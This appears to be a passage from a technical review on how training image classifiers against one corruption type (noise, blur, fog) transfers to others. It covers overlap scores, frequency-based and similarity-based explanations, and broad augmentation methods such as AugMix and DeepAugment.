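A transfer matrix shows more about how protection carries over than a test on a single pair of corruptions. To build one, researchers train one network on each corruption type, test every network on every type, and compare the results with those of a network trained on clean images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici did this for all 15 ImageNet-C types in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), using 100 of the ImageNet classes and corrupting half of the training images.

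They first calculate how much of its clean accuracy each network keeps under a corruption. Let K(a, b) be that fraction for a network trained on type a and tested on type b, and let K(0, b) be the fraction for a network trained only on clean images. The share of the specialist's gain that carries over from a to b is

T(a, b) = [K(a, b) − K(0, b)] / [K(b, b) − K(0, b)]

and the overlapping score of the two types is the average over both directions, with negative values set to zero:

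overlap(a, b) = max{ 0, ½ · [T(a, b) + T(b, a)] }

Suppose that in fog, a network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy, one trained on fog keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 50%. Fog training then adds 50 points and noise training adds 10, so T is 10/50, or 0.2. If fog training gives no protection against noise, T in that direction is 0, and the overlap, which is the average of the two, is 0.1.

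Laugros and colleagues found that the three ImageNet-C noises overlap strongly. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlap significantly with one another. The pattern was very similar in two network architectures.

Laugros and colleagues created two corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the image with a uniform border, and the other, "obstruction", covers a random square. They tested a ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues had trained on noise produced by a second network to cause as many errors as possible. Its mean corruption error on the noises, blurs and pixelation was 60%, compared with 81% for a standard ResNet-50, but on the other ImageNet-C types it was 68%, compared with 73%. Under obstruction, its error was 71%, higher than the standard network's 63%. Mud on a lens is much more like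 obstruction than noise, so a network could score better on ImageNet-C and still make more errors when mud covers part of a car's camera.

Because the overlapping score averages both directions and cuts off at zero, it can't show that training on corruption a helps with b while training on b harms performance on a. This happens among blurs. The table gives top-5 accuracies for the VGG-16 network that Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned on mixtures of sharp and blurred images.

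| Blur added in fine-tuning | Test: defocus, radius 8 | Test: camera shake | Test: horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Camera shake | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training on camera shake helped with both defocus and motion blur, whereas training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly harmed performance on motion blur. A likely reason is that the simulated shake is more varied. It follows many irregular paths, some of which resemble straight motion, while defocus spreads every point evenly in all directions. If so, a developer who can train on only one kind of blur should choose the most varied one.

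Protection also carries over between some types of noise better than others. After Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, the median amount of uniform noise needed to cause an error rose from 39.1 to 74.9, almost exactly the same improvement as for Gaussian noise. Both change nearly every pixel by a limited amount, unlike salt-and-pepper noise. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) tests this difference with a family of random noises, in which L0 noise limits only the number of altered pixels. Training on L0 noise made classifiers very robust to L0 noise, but less robust to the other noises than training on those noises did. Training on the other noises protected against one another, but not effectively against L0 noise.

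This fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that protection did not carry over between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. It is harder to reconcile with the strong overlap that Laugros and colleagues measured between Gaussian noise and impulse noise, a form of salt-and-pepper. Severity may partly explain the difference, since Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

### Newer matrices

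A more recent matrix of results looks much more encouraging. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, made 15 copies of a network trained on clean images and repaired each for one corruption type. They trained each copy to base its answer on the same regions of an image whether the image was clean or corrupted, then fine-tuned it on both kinds of image. Testing each copy on the 14 types it had not been trained on gives 210 pairs of training and test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, only 7 pairs got worse, six after training on contrast and one after training on fog. Corruption error fell by more than 20 points in many of the other pairs. On ImageNet-C, 138 pairs held steady or improved and 72 got worse, by an average of 0.84 points.

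These results show that a network can be repaired for one corruption without much damage elsewhere. But they are weak evidence about ordinary corruption augmentation, because the method also matches image regions. When Zhang and colleagues left out the matching, the corruption error for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 fell only from 186% to 166%, even though the network had trained on that noise. Other teams got large gains from the same kind of training, so this comparison probably understates what plain fine-tuning can do. The benchmark also matters, since harm was rare on tiny images with ten classes but affected a third of the pairs on larger photographs with 1,000 classes.

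*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers a wider range of image changes, but tunes each one to cause errors, as an attacker would. Training on Gabor noise, a pattern of small stripes, improved robustness to many other changes, including elastic distortion. Training on JPEG-style changes reduced robustness to other types the most, and training on wood-grain patterns reduced robustness to common corruptions. In the matrix of Laugros and colleagues, by contrast, JPEG compression overlapped positively with noise and blur. Results for an optimised change may therefore be a poor guide to results for its everyday version.

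Outside classification, some evidence that the protection carries over comes from animal re-identification, the task of recognising the same individual in different photographs. *DARA* (2026) adds small trainable modules to an existing network to correct for image damage. It beat standard fine-tuning on all four animal datasets when tested on corruptions left out of training. In a separate test that moved the network from one herd of cattle to another, DARA's retrieval score on corrupted photographs was 39.3%, against 28.7% for standard fine-tuning. Training the whole network on corrupted images scored higher than both, at 45.9%.

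Such a result is more impressive when the left-out corruptions differ more from those used in training. *BIRD* (2025), for example, trains networks using a teacher that was trained on the main ImageNet-C types, then tests them on the benchmark's four extra types. Each extra type belongs to a family already represented in the teacher's training, so this is a fairly mild test. Leaving out a whole family, such as all the blurs, would be closer to what happens when a car encounters something its developers did not anticipate.

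### From one severity to another

Transfer between severities of one corruption type is generally easier than transfer between types, but it isn't symmetrical either. Vasiljevic and colleagues compared models trained at one blur radius with specialists trained at the radius being tested. Training at radius 8 gave about half of the specialist's gain at radius 4, but training at radius 4 gave only about a fifth of the specialist's gain at radius 8.

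Training at a medium severity can work well across a range of severities. Zhang and colleagues generated all their training corruptions at severity 3 and tested at all five levels. On CIFAR-10-C, the repaired network's corruption error for Gaussian noise was 37%, down from 186%.

In the traffic-sign experiments of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, training on moderate rain worked better for heavy rain than training on heavy rain did. Training severity also affected how accurate the models' confidence was. On snow at severity 2, the strongest method's confidence was off by 3.6 percentage points after training at severity 2 and by 4.1 points after training at severity 5.

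It is also unclear whether a network trained on corrupted images does better as the test images get cleaner. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that, for any fixed level of noise in training, their small networks were most accurate on clean test images. The σ-overfitting that Kireev and colleagues observed in a deeper network suggests the opposite. Developers therefore need to test on mild corruption as well as extreme corruption.

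The training severity that works best against a known corruption may also differ from the one that transfers best to other types. Rusak and colleagues compared training at the five Gaussian noise strengths in ImageNet-C with training only at σ = 0.5, stronger than all five. Their averages imply that training at the five strengths worked better on the noise types, at about 65% against 59%. On the other 12 types, training at the single stronger level worked better, at 47.1% against 45.2%.

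## Why does training on one corruption fail to protect against another?

Training on a corruption favours the cues that survive it, so a different corruption that damages those cues can do more harm than it did before the training. This doesn't tell a developer which corruptions to worry about, but researchers have proposed two ways to predict that. One compares the coarseness of the detail each corruption affects, and the other measures how similarly a trained network represents them.

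### A trade-off between two cues

In a made-up example, each image has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features that both equal y. A linear model multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and answers +1 if the sum is positive. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the clean data perfectly. Training that picks the smallest such weights, the minimum-norm solution, gives (0.5, 0.5).

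Training with random noise on feature 1 alone adds σ²w₁² to the loss, by the penalty formula for noisy training, so the only weights with zero loss are now (0, 1).

Take an image with y = 1 and a new corruption that lowers feature 2 by 1.2, from 1 to −0.2:

- The model trained on clean data outputs 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.2) = 0.4, which is right.
- The model trained with noise outputs 0 · 1 + 1 · (−0.2) = −0.2, which is wrong.

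When damage lowers feature 1, the noise-trained model stays correct however large the drop, while the clean-trained model fails once the drop exceeds 2.

Keeping most of the training data clean does not help in this example. When 10% of the data is polluted, the penalty is ten times smaller, but (0, 1) is still the only solution with zero loss. Real images rarely contain a second cue exactly as good as the one the network stops using, so training on clean images as well should normally keep some weight on both cues.

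*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) derives, for a small convolutional network, that augmentation can change the relative importance of features and makes the network more likely to pick up features that are informative but hard to learn. The effect was more pronounced in non-linear models such as neural networks. The paper presents this as a benefit of augmentation, but whether it helps in use depends on what happens to the newly favoured features there.

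### Coarse and fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes the cues as spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform splits an image into striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Wide stripes are low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, such as the red face of a stop sign against a grey sky. Narrow stripes are high frequencies, which carry edges, lettering and texture.

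Blur and fog have different effects on a row of pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7. The row's low-frequency part is its average, 0.6, and its high-frequency part alternates between −0.1 and +0.1. A simple blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour removes the alternation and leaves the average unchanged. A uniform fog that halves each pixel's brightness and adds 0.45 turns the row into 0.70, 0.80, 0.70, 0.80. This raises the average by 0.15 but shrinks the alternation by only 0.05. Since energy is proportional to the square of the change, 90% of the energy of this corruption is at the lowest frequency.

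Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, on average, while photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first. Yin and colleagues therefore call it a high-frequency corruption, relative to natural images. Many blurs are also high-frequency, because they remove or alter fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast are low-frequency.

Networks can classify images using either low or high spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when only low frequencies remained and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50% with only high frequencies, which people can barely see. A network that loses one kind of detail can therefore use the other, and training can shift its reliance toward either.

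### Mapping a network's sensitivity

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues drew a Fourier heat map:

1. Choose one frequency and make a wave pattern U that contains only that frequency, scaled to length 1.
2. Add the pattern to every test image X at a fixed strength v and with a random sign r, giving X + r · v · U. Do this separately for each colour channel.
3. Measure the network's error rate on these images.
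4. Colour one cell of the map by that error rate, then repeat for the next frequency. Low frequencies go in the centre of the map and high ones towards the edges.

For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and set v to 4, which changes a pixel by about an eighth of the brightness range. A network trained on clean images had high error at almost all frequencies except the very lowest. Training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the error at higher frequencies but increased it at the lowest.

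One test of this used noise filtered to contain only some frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the network trained on clean images made fewer than half as many errors as the one trained on noisy images. With high-frequency noise, the network trained on noisy images did far better.

The same division appears in the results on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Adversarial training means training on images altered to make the model misclassify them. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an automated search chose for high accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes those corruptions.

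| Test images | Clean training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 92.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
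| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 types | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by about 25 points under shot noise but lowered it by about 25 under loss of contrast. Average accuracy rose by more than five points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen an improvement, but mean corruption error (mCE) barely changed. Here mCE is measured relative to the clean-trained network, which makes few errors under fog, so extra errors there increase mCE sharply. The error rate in fog rose from 10.0% to 28.1%, a corruption error of 280, while the corruption error for shot noise fell to 24. Adversarial training also raised average accuracy, but its mCE was worse than with no protection, for the same reason.

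On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and under reduced contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%. Every training image in these experiments received noise, at a strength drawn at random between zero and a maximum. Rusak and colleagues kept half their training images clean and reported an average gain across the 12 non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. The different training methods may explain some of the difference in results, but an average over 12 corruptions could also hide a loss on fog.

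If frequency causes the trade-off, the same trade-off should appear without any noise in training. Yin and colleagues produced it by putting a filter in front of the network. On CIFAR-10, a filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% and under shot noise from 67.7% to 74.5%, but lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 81.9%. On ImageNet, a filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy on fog and contrast and lowered it on the other ten corruption types they tested. This is better evidence than the heat maps because the filters change only which frequencies reach the network.

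### More evidence for the frequency explanation

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) produced the trade-off inside the network by penalising differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output, which smooths away fine detail. They added this penalty to AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed copies of a training image. On 100 ImageNet classes, the penalty lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. It improved results on high-frequency corruptions and made them worse on brightness, contrast and fog.

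One remedy was to train two networks and average their predictions. The high-frequency network was trained on noise and blur with the smoothing penalty, and the low-frequency network on changes of contrast. The combination improved results on both clean and corrupted images. This suggests that the conflict comes partly from training a single network to do without both kinds of detail, though running two networks in a car or drone doubles the computation.

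The order in which a model learns image frequencies can also affect which corruptions it withstands. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that starts with low-frequency image content and adds high frequencies later. The resulting models were more robust to brightness, contrast, fog and frost than the baseline, although neither was trained on corrupted images. The paper attributes this to a stronger reliance on high frequencies. That explanation fits Yin and colleagues' results, but it is an inference from the test scores.

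The most damaging corruption also depends on the task. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied images in which fine patterns matter more than object outlines, including microscope slides of tissue, textiles and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images took most of their accuracy from a few low frequencies, which carry features such as shading, even though the higher frequencies were better predictors. Fog at the mildest ImageNet-C severity cut accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur hardly affected it. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used a wider range of frequencies, accuracy in fog stayed close to accuracy on clean images.

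When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, accuracy improved by up to 10% on clean images and 40% in fog. Part of the gain in fog probably came from the filter removing much of the fog, because they applied it after corrupting the test images. The gain on clean images is therefore better evidence that the networks had been using the wrong cues. This result gives developers of medical software a reason not to assume that noise training is harmless. If a model for tissue slides already depends on shading and overall colour, noise training could make it rely on them more, although Şirin and colleagues did not test this.

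### Where frequency fails as a predictor

Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matches that of the fog corruption. If frequency were all that mattered, this training should protect against fog.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
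| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training reduced accuracy on foggy images at every severity, by 28 percentage points at the highest, even though the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine, high-frequency detail far more easily than coarse, low-frequency detail, because natural images have so much of their content at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that the fog noise matches the fog only in its strength at each frequency. Real fog shifts every pixel towards the same pale colour, so the change depends on the image underneath. The noise is independent of the image and darkens an area as often as it brightens it. Saikia and colleagues' low-frequency specialist supports this explanation, because it was trained on contrast changes,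 which alter an image much as fog does.

A network's frequency bias is also a poor guide to its overall robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. They measured each network's low-frequency bias by dividing its accuracy on images containing only low frequencies by its accuracy on complete images, and measured high-frequency bias in the same way. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness to corruptions. High-frequency bias correlated with better robustness, but the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

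That result does not necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy over several robustness benchmarks. If a network becomes more accurate on noise but less accurate on fog, its average may not change, so the correlation could fail to show a real trade-off. Their result does rule out the simple advice to make networks depend on low frequencies. Many people had hoped this would help, since human vision also depends less on the finest detail.

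### Similarity as a network measures it

Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of each image, using a different basic transformation for each network. None of the transformations was a blur, but networks trained with geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while networks trained with colour changes did no better. Several shifted copies of a picture laid on top of one another look much like motion blur, so the training set included something very like the test corruption even though motion blur itself was excluded.

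To measure such likeness, they used a network trained with ordinary augmentation. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer, just before the final classification, for an image x. The position of a transformation t in the feature space is the average change it causes there:

f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Two transformations are perceptually similar if their positions are close together, even if their pixel values differ greatly. "Perceptual" here refers to what a network registers, and the measure does not come from experiments with people.

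An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, so its distance from a corruption needs a definition too. Mintun and colleagues use the minimal sample distance, or MSD. Draw a large sample S of transformations from the scheme, and take the distance from the corruption's average position to the closest one:

MSD = minimum over a in S of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They used 100 images, 100 versions of each corruption and 100,000 sampled transformations.

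An invented example shows why the MSD uses the closest transformation rather than the average. Suppose a corruption is at (3, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space. A broad scheme produces transformations at (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, 4), and a narrow one produces them at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The narrow scheme's average position is 2 away from the corruption, and the broad scheme's is about 3.6 away. But the MSD is 2 for the narrow scheme and 1 for the broad one, because the broad scheme's transformation at (3, 1) is very like the corruption.

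The choice makes sense only if an occasional similar example is enough to protect a network. To check this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was nearly zero, which they attribute to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. The result fits the German Aerospace Center's finding that a small share of corrupted training images provides most of the protection.

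They found much the same with AugMix, where including transformations similar to the test corruptions mattered much more than how often they appeared. Training normally draws about five million different AugMix transformations, but a fixed set of about 1,000 random ones worked equally well. Choosing the transformations closest to the test corruptions improved average accuracy by only about one point, whereas choosing the least similar lowered it by about five.

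The main test covered 512 augmentation schemes, made up of every subset of nine basic transformations (five geometric and four based on colour). For each scheme, Mintun and colleagues trained a network and compared the scheme's MSD with the network's error on each of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if distance and error put the schemes in exactly the same order. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types, including 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur and 0.68 for fog. Measuring the distances with a different network gave similar results.

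Part of the correlation may come from variety. A scheme with more transformations is more likely to include one close to a given corruption, and training on more varied images may help for other reasons. But individual transformations had fairly specific effects. Schemes that included solarising, which creates bright pixels, were closer to impulse noise and had lower error on it. Schemes that included horizontal shifts were closer to motion blur and had lower error on that.

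Mintun and colleagues' distance predicts poorly in several cases:

- The rank correlation was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness is hard to capture because it is a single property that varies a lot between images.
- On fog, the distance of AutoAugment did not predict its error, although the correlation across the 512 schemes was reasonable.
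- When they searched for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, the measure placed one speckled noise far from everything, although it resembles impulse noise and every augmentation they tested helped against it.

A developer could use the distance to decide which corruptions to test first, but a small distance to fog would be weak evidence that a car can drive in it.

### How the two explanations fit together

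Similarity explains a lack of protection better than it explains harm. If the training images resemble nothing in the test, we would expect no gain, but the definition of MSD doesn't imply a result worse than clean training. Yet noise training nearly tripled the error in fog on CIFAR-10. To explain that increase, we need a shift in the cues the network uses, as in the two-feature example, and we can identify some of those cues by their frequency.

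Similarity between corruptions explains differences that broad frequency groups miss. In Yin and colleagues' results, noise training added 24 points under glass blur but lost about one under defocus blur and nearly four under motion blur. Blurs mostly affect high frequencies, so frequency alone would suggest that noise training helps against all three. Mintun and colleagues note that glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels at random, so in their feature space it resembles noise more than blur.

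Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out each corruption type in the benchmark in turn and trained CIFAR-10 networks on the others at the same severity. When they left out shot noise, accuracy on it still rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, recovering about 90% of what the clean-trained network loses under that noise. When they left out fog, accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, recovering about a tenth of the loss. The benchmark includes other corruptions that closely resemble shot noise, but few that resemble fog. For reduced contrast, which one might expect to resemble fog, training on the other types recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy.

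The direction of the detail may matter as well as its fineness. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on defocus slightly harmed accuracy under horizontal motion blur. Defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while horizontal motion leaves detail that runs along the motion, such as horizontal edges, largely intact. A network that has learned to ignore all fine detail can't use what is left. This would explain the harm, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

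The two explanations therefore mostly complement each other. Mintun and colleagues note that frequency can affect error independently of similarity. They suspect it explains results with Stylized-ImageNet, a training set of photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. These images look like none of the test corruptions, but repainting destroys texture, so training on them may help mainly against high-frequency corruptions. Fog noise could separate the two explanations further. It has the same frequencies as fog but probably a different position in the feature space, and measuring the distance between the two would show whether similarity predicts the failure.

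Neither explanation easily accounts for corruptions that block part of the view, such as the border and the random square that Laugros and colleagues placed over images. Three of the four robust networks they tested did worse than a standard network on both corruptions. Covering an area removes both coarse and fine detail, so the effect is hard to predict from frequency. Perhaps networks trained to ignore texture need to see more of an object's outline, whereas a small visible patch is enough to recognise a texture.

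### What changes inside the network

Recent work looks for the cause in the layers of the network. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues measured how much the internal signals change when a corruption h changes the image x. For a feature whose value is z on the clean image and ẑ on the corrupted one, the sensitivity is

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

A feature counts as robust if D is below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the early layers of a ResNet-18 had a high proportion of robust features, and the proportion fell steadily with depth.

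A low D doesn't make a feature useful, since a feature that never changes would have the lowest possible D but carry no information about the class. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether robust features matter for classification. They ranked the features in the first stage of the network by D, switched off either the more robust half or the less robust half, and trained a new final classifier on clean images. Across the 15 corruption types they examined, accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when the more robust half remained.

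The experiment gives only indirect evidence about transfer, because it ranked the features separately for each corruption. The features that are stable under noise might not be the ones that are stable in fog. There is some sign of overlap, since the paper's training method gave consistent gains whichever transformations were used to select robust features. The method selects and varies these features early in training. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

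In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, then asked where in the network augmentation has its effect. They trained simple classifiers on the output of different layers of a ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each lost on corrupted images. AugMix, Mixup (which blends pairs of images) and a modern training recipe all made this drop in accuracy considerably smaller in the deep layers, but barely changed it in the first layers.

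This could help explain why protection is so specific. If the first layers still pass on a distorted signal, the deeper layers have to learn to compensate, and what they learn for one distortion may not suit another. However, the three methods are broad, and the study did not look at networks trained on a single corruption, so the link to failed transfer is still a hypothesis.

The early layers of a ResNet-18 were more robust at the start of training, when their outputs for clean and corrupted versions of the same image were most alike. The outputs later drifted apart, more so at higher severities. To preserve the early state, Yang and colleagues stopped updating the first layers early in training while the rest of the network kept learning. For a ResNet-50 trained without AugMix or Mixup, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning the first layers to an earlier state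 partway through training, and then changing them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%. These gains are modest compared with those from training on a known corruption, but they required no training on any of the test corruptions.

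## Can a broad mixture of augmentations protect against unknown corruptions?

Broad mixtures of augmentations protect against some corruptions that weren't in the training set, though less than ImageNet-C scores suggest. If a few similar training images are enough to protect a network against a corruption, as the evidence on similarity suggests, developers who can't predict the corruption can train on many different image changes and hope that one is similar enough.

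### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build their training images from simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it or posterising it, which reduces the number of brightness levels. One training step works like this:

1. Make three copies of the image x and apply to each a random chain of one, two or three operations. Call the results x₁, x₂ and x₃.
2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and blend the copies into w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.
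3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original: m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixed image.
5. Run the network on the original and both mixed images. Update it so that it classifies the original correctly and gives similar answers for all three.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.80 in the original and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.90 in the three transformed copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies blend to 0.54. With m = 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 · 0.80 + 0.6 · 0.54, or about 0.64.

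Longer chains would also produce variety, but after many operations an image may no longer show its class. Blending in the original image limits this damage. With the default settings, every value of the blending weight m is equally likely, so the original makes up half of the final image on average.

The "similar answers" in step 5 come from an extra term in the loss. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two mixed images, and let M be their average. The loss is

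L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ · [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

L is the ordinary classification loss, and λ is the weight of the extra term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. KL(p‖M) is the sum over classes of p · ln(p/M), and it grows as p moves away from M. Suppose the only classes are "stop" and "yield", and the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three images. The divergence is then about 0.14, and it would be zero if the three probabilities were the same. The classification loss uses the label y only with the original image, so the mixed images affect training only through the divergence.

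On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the average error of one network from 26.9% to 11.2%. Most of the reduction came from variety alone. A single random chain of augmentations per image, without blending or the agreement term, lowered the error to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and the agreement term brought it to 11.2%. AugMix also made confidence estimates more accurate. Averaged over four networks, their root-mean-square error on CIFAR-10-C was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 23.0 after standard training.

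With AugMix, a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. Error fell on all 15 corruption types, including fog and contrast, where training on Gaussian noise alone had raised it. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Longer training may account for some of the improvement, because the AugMix model was trained for 180 passes through the training set rather than the more usual 90.

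Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and used no noise or blur, so none of the 15 test types appeared in training. However, the training images may still have included similar effects. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising looks much like JPEG compression, and that blended copies of a shifted image look like motion blur.

### Other ways to add variety

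Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only to a random square of the image, is intermediate between two older methods. It is the same as ordinary noise training when the square covers the whole image, and close to Cutout, which blanks out a square, when the square is small and the noise is very strong. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues checked how much of the benefit came from the noise types in the benchmark. On a version of ImageNet-C without the extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 13% relative to standard training. The reduction was only 3% when the noise types were excluded from the benchmark.

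In adversarial noise training (ANT), Rusak and colleagues used a small second network to generate the noise instead of picking a formula for it. Training alternates between updating this generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. The generator treats every pixel separately, and the total strength of its noise is fixed, so it can't raise the loss simply by adding more noise. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and 20% gets noise from earlier versions. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% rather than 51.1%, presumably because the classifier lost some of its protection against older noise.

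ANT nearly doubled the amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error, compared with training on Gaussian noise. But on the 12 non-noise corruption types in ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 47.7%, barely more than the 47.1% from training on Gaussian noise. A second version let the generator produce small clumps instead of isolated specks. This improved accuracy on snow, which the clumps resemble, but the average across the 12 types was 47.0%.

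A mixture of different noises seems to help more than a single noise made harder. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, define the family that includes L0 noise by how they measure the size of a change:

size = ( sum over pixel values of |change|^p )^(1/p)

At p = 2, the p-norm of a change to an image is its ordinary length, and as p grows, the norm approaches the largest change to any single pixel value. The researchers treat L0 noise, the case p = 0, separately. For each p, they draw random changes up to a maximum size.

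Their tests on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, included 15 corruption types that are not pixel noise. A network with standard training had an average error of 46.2% on these. Training on a single value of p gave errors between 44.2% and 47.0%, so it was sometimes worse than standard training. A random mixture of p = 0, p = 2 and the limit of infinite p gave 41.8%, and a mixture of nine values did no better. The three-way mixture raised the error on clean images from 23.2% to 26.0%.

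*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepAugment, which changes images in far more varied ways than adding noise does. It passes each photograph through a neural network that turns one image into another, such as one built for compression or for increasing resolution. It also damages the network at random, for instance by setting some of its weights or internal signals to zero or reversing their sign. The object stays recognisable, but its colours and textures change in ways that would be hard to write down as a formula. The classifier then trains on the distorted and clean photographs together.

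"The Many Faces of Robustness" also tested DeepAugment on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DeepAugment lowered the error on these from 63.9% to 57.8%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. The training augmentations did not simulate embroidery, so this is evidence that broad augmentation can help with unplanned changes of texture, although the networks still got more than half of the pictures wrong.

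### Worst cases and the coverage assumption

DeepAugment damages its image networks at random, whereas Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search for the damage that hurts the classifier most. Let f be the classifier with parameters θ, and let c be an image-to-image network with weights φ. Training looks for

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ν of L( f_θ(c_{φ+δ}(x)), y ) ]

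Here δ is a change to the weights of c, and ν limits its size relative to the weights in each layer. Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015, a change of at most 1.5% per layer, produced varied images that still showed their object. Combined with earlier methods, this approach reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C to 7.83%, compared with 8.11% for DeepAugment and 10.90% for AugMix.

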